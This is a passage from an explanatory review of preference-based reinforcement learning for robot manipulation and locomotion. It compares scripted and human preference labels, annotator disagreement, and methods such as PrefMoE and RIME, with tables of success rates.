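0.75 × 100% + 0.25 × 50% = 87.5%

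This looks like a good result, although the model can't distinguish a good grasp from a poor one. The test clips should also include attempts by the final policy, since such attempts could have exposed the errors in Tien and colleagues' reward models.

### Do human and scripted labels give the same results?

Kim and colleagues made the most direct comparison on manipulation tasks. They trained the same reward models on scripted labels and on labels they provided themselves. The recordings came from either one skilled operator or six operators of varying skill.

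| Recordings | True reward | Standard model, scripted | Standard model, human | Preference Transformer, scripted | Preference Transformer, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a cube, one operator | 96.8% | 95.8% | 84.8% | 92.5% | 91.8% |
| Lifting a cube, six operators | 86.8% | 92.3% | 91.0% | 93.0% | 86.8% |
| Moving a can, one operator | 74.5% | 62.3% | 68.0% | 69.8% | 69.8% |
| Moving a can, six operators | 56.3% | 59.0% | 47.5% | 55.3% | 50.5% |
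| Average | 78.6% | 77.3% | 72.8% | 77.6% | 74.7% |

Human labels led to slightly lower success on average, but not consistently. The gap was much larger on walking and hopping, where the standard model's average score fell from 80 to 62. Kim and colleagues also found that people's labels often differed from the program's. In one pair, the program gave the higher rating to a robot that was closer to the goal but had flipped over.

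The manipulation results probably understate the difference between people and programs. The labellers were told to put grasping first and to consider how far the object had moved only if the clips were nearly tied. This rule resembles a staged reward, so the labels don't show what people would have preferred without it.

The scripted teacher had a different limitation. Its reward counted only success, so it couldn't distinguish a near miss from a wild miss if both clips ended before the robot succeeded. Policies trained on its labels still did well, perhaps because the recordings were good enough to imitate.

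Human labels aren't always harder to learn from. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) found that one existing method did much worse with scripted labels than with human ones. Gao and colleagues' method closed the box 56% of the time with 200 human labels and 41% of the time with 200 scripted ones, though that difference could be due to chance.

### Do people agree with each other?

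Two people may disagree about which of two clips is better, and the same person may answer differently a week later. Kim and colleagues did the labelling themselves partly because they expected labels from crowdsourcing sites to be noisy. For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) crowdsourced human feedback for 30 simulated tasks and filtered the data twice to remove unreliable labels.

Labels can still be useful when people disagree. In a small study by Shin and colleagues, six people each answered 100 queries about a ball in a maze. A policy trained on everyone's answers did better than most of the policies trained on one person's answers.

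PrefMoE tries to learn from conflicting labels without discarding any. It trains four reward models, called *experts*, and a router that decides how much to rely on each one for a given clip:

rₜ = Σₖ gₖ(clip) · rₜᵏ

Here rₜᵏ is expert k's score for step t, and gₖ is its weight. The weights add up to one, and an extra loss term stops the router from relying on a single expert.

On five Meta-World tasks, PrefMoE averaged 74.6% success, compared with 73.4% for a version with one expert. It did better on three tasks but worse on opening a door (75% against 81%) and slightly worse on closing a window. The average difference is too small to show a real benefit for manipulation.

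The gain was larger on walking, running and hopping, where the average score rose from 77 to 84. On these tasks, PrefMoE's advantage over the single expert was negligible with labels from 10 annotators but substantial with labels from 100. When the researchers flipped another 30% of the labels, PrefMoE kept 88% of its score and the single expert kept 74%. They ran neither test on manipulation tasks.

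The PrefMoE paper suggests that different annotators care about different phases of a task, and that the model's experts learn these different criteria. But the router receives only the clip, not the identity of the person who judged it, so PrefMoE can apply different criteria to different kinds of clips but can't learn that two people want different things from the same clip. If half the annotators prefer clip A and half prefer clip B, the model still gives each clip one score, and the best it can do is predict a 50% preference.

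The same experiments included a version of RIME, which tries to filter out wrong labels. On manipulation it averaged 62.5%, almost the same as the standard reward model's 62.7%. The researchers suspect RIME discarded useful answers about clips near the boundary between two phases. This would be an important problem for multi-stage tasks, but they didn't test this explanation or report how often the annotators disagreed.

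Researchers could easily measure how consistent people's answers are by repeating a tenth of the queries later in the session and counting how often the answers match. If a person gives their usual answer with probability q each time, two answers match with probability q² + (1 − q)², so a match rate of 82% would imply a q of about 90%. Comparing the match rates for pairs of clips from the same stage and pairs from different stages would also show whether pairs from different stages confuse people.

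### Why use scripted teachers at all?

Scripted teachers make experiments possible that would take too long with people. Luan and colleagues compared STAIR and PEBBLE on door opening using four label budgets and five runs per method, which adds up to 175,000 labels. At three to five seconds per label, one person would need 146 to 243 hours for this single task. The runs can't share labels because each one selects its own queries.

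Using a program as the labeller also lets researchers test every method under the same conditions. They can change one feature of the program, such as its error rate, and measure the effect, and they can judge the result against the true reward, which they know. People get tired, improve with practice and may change their minds, so it is harder to tell whether a difference in results comes from the method or the labeller.

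Small human studies could make scripted teachers more realistic. For example, researchers could ask people to compare a few hundred pairs of clips, estimate how often they favour the later stage and how often they contradict themselves, and build those rates into the scripted teacher. They could then use this teacher for large comparisons of methods and check the best ones with new labellers on a physical robot.
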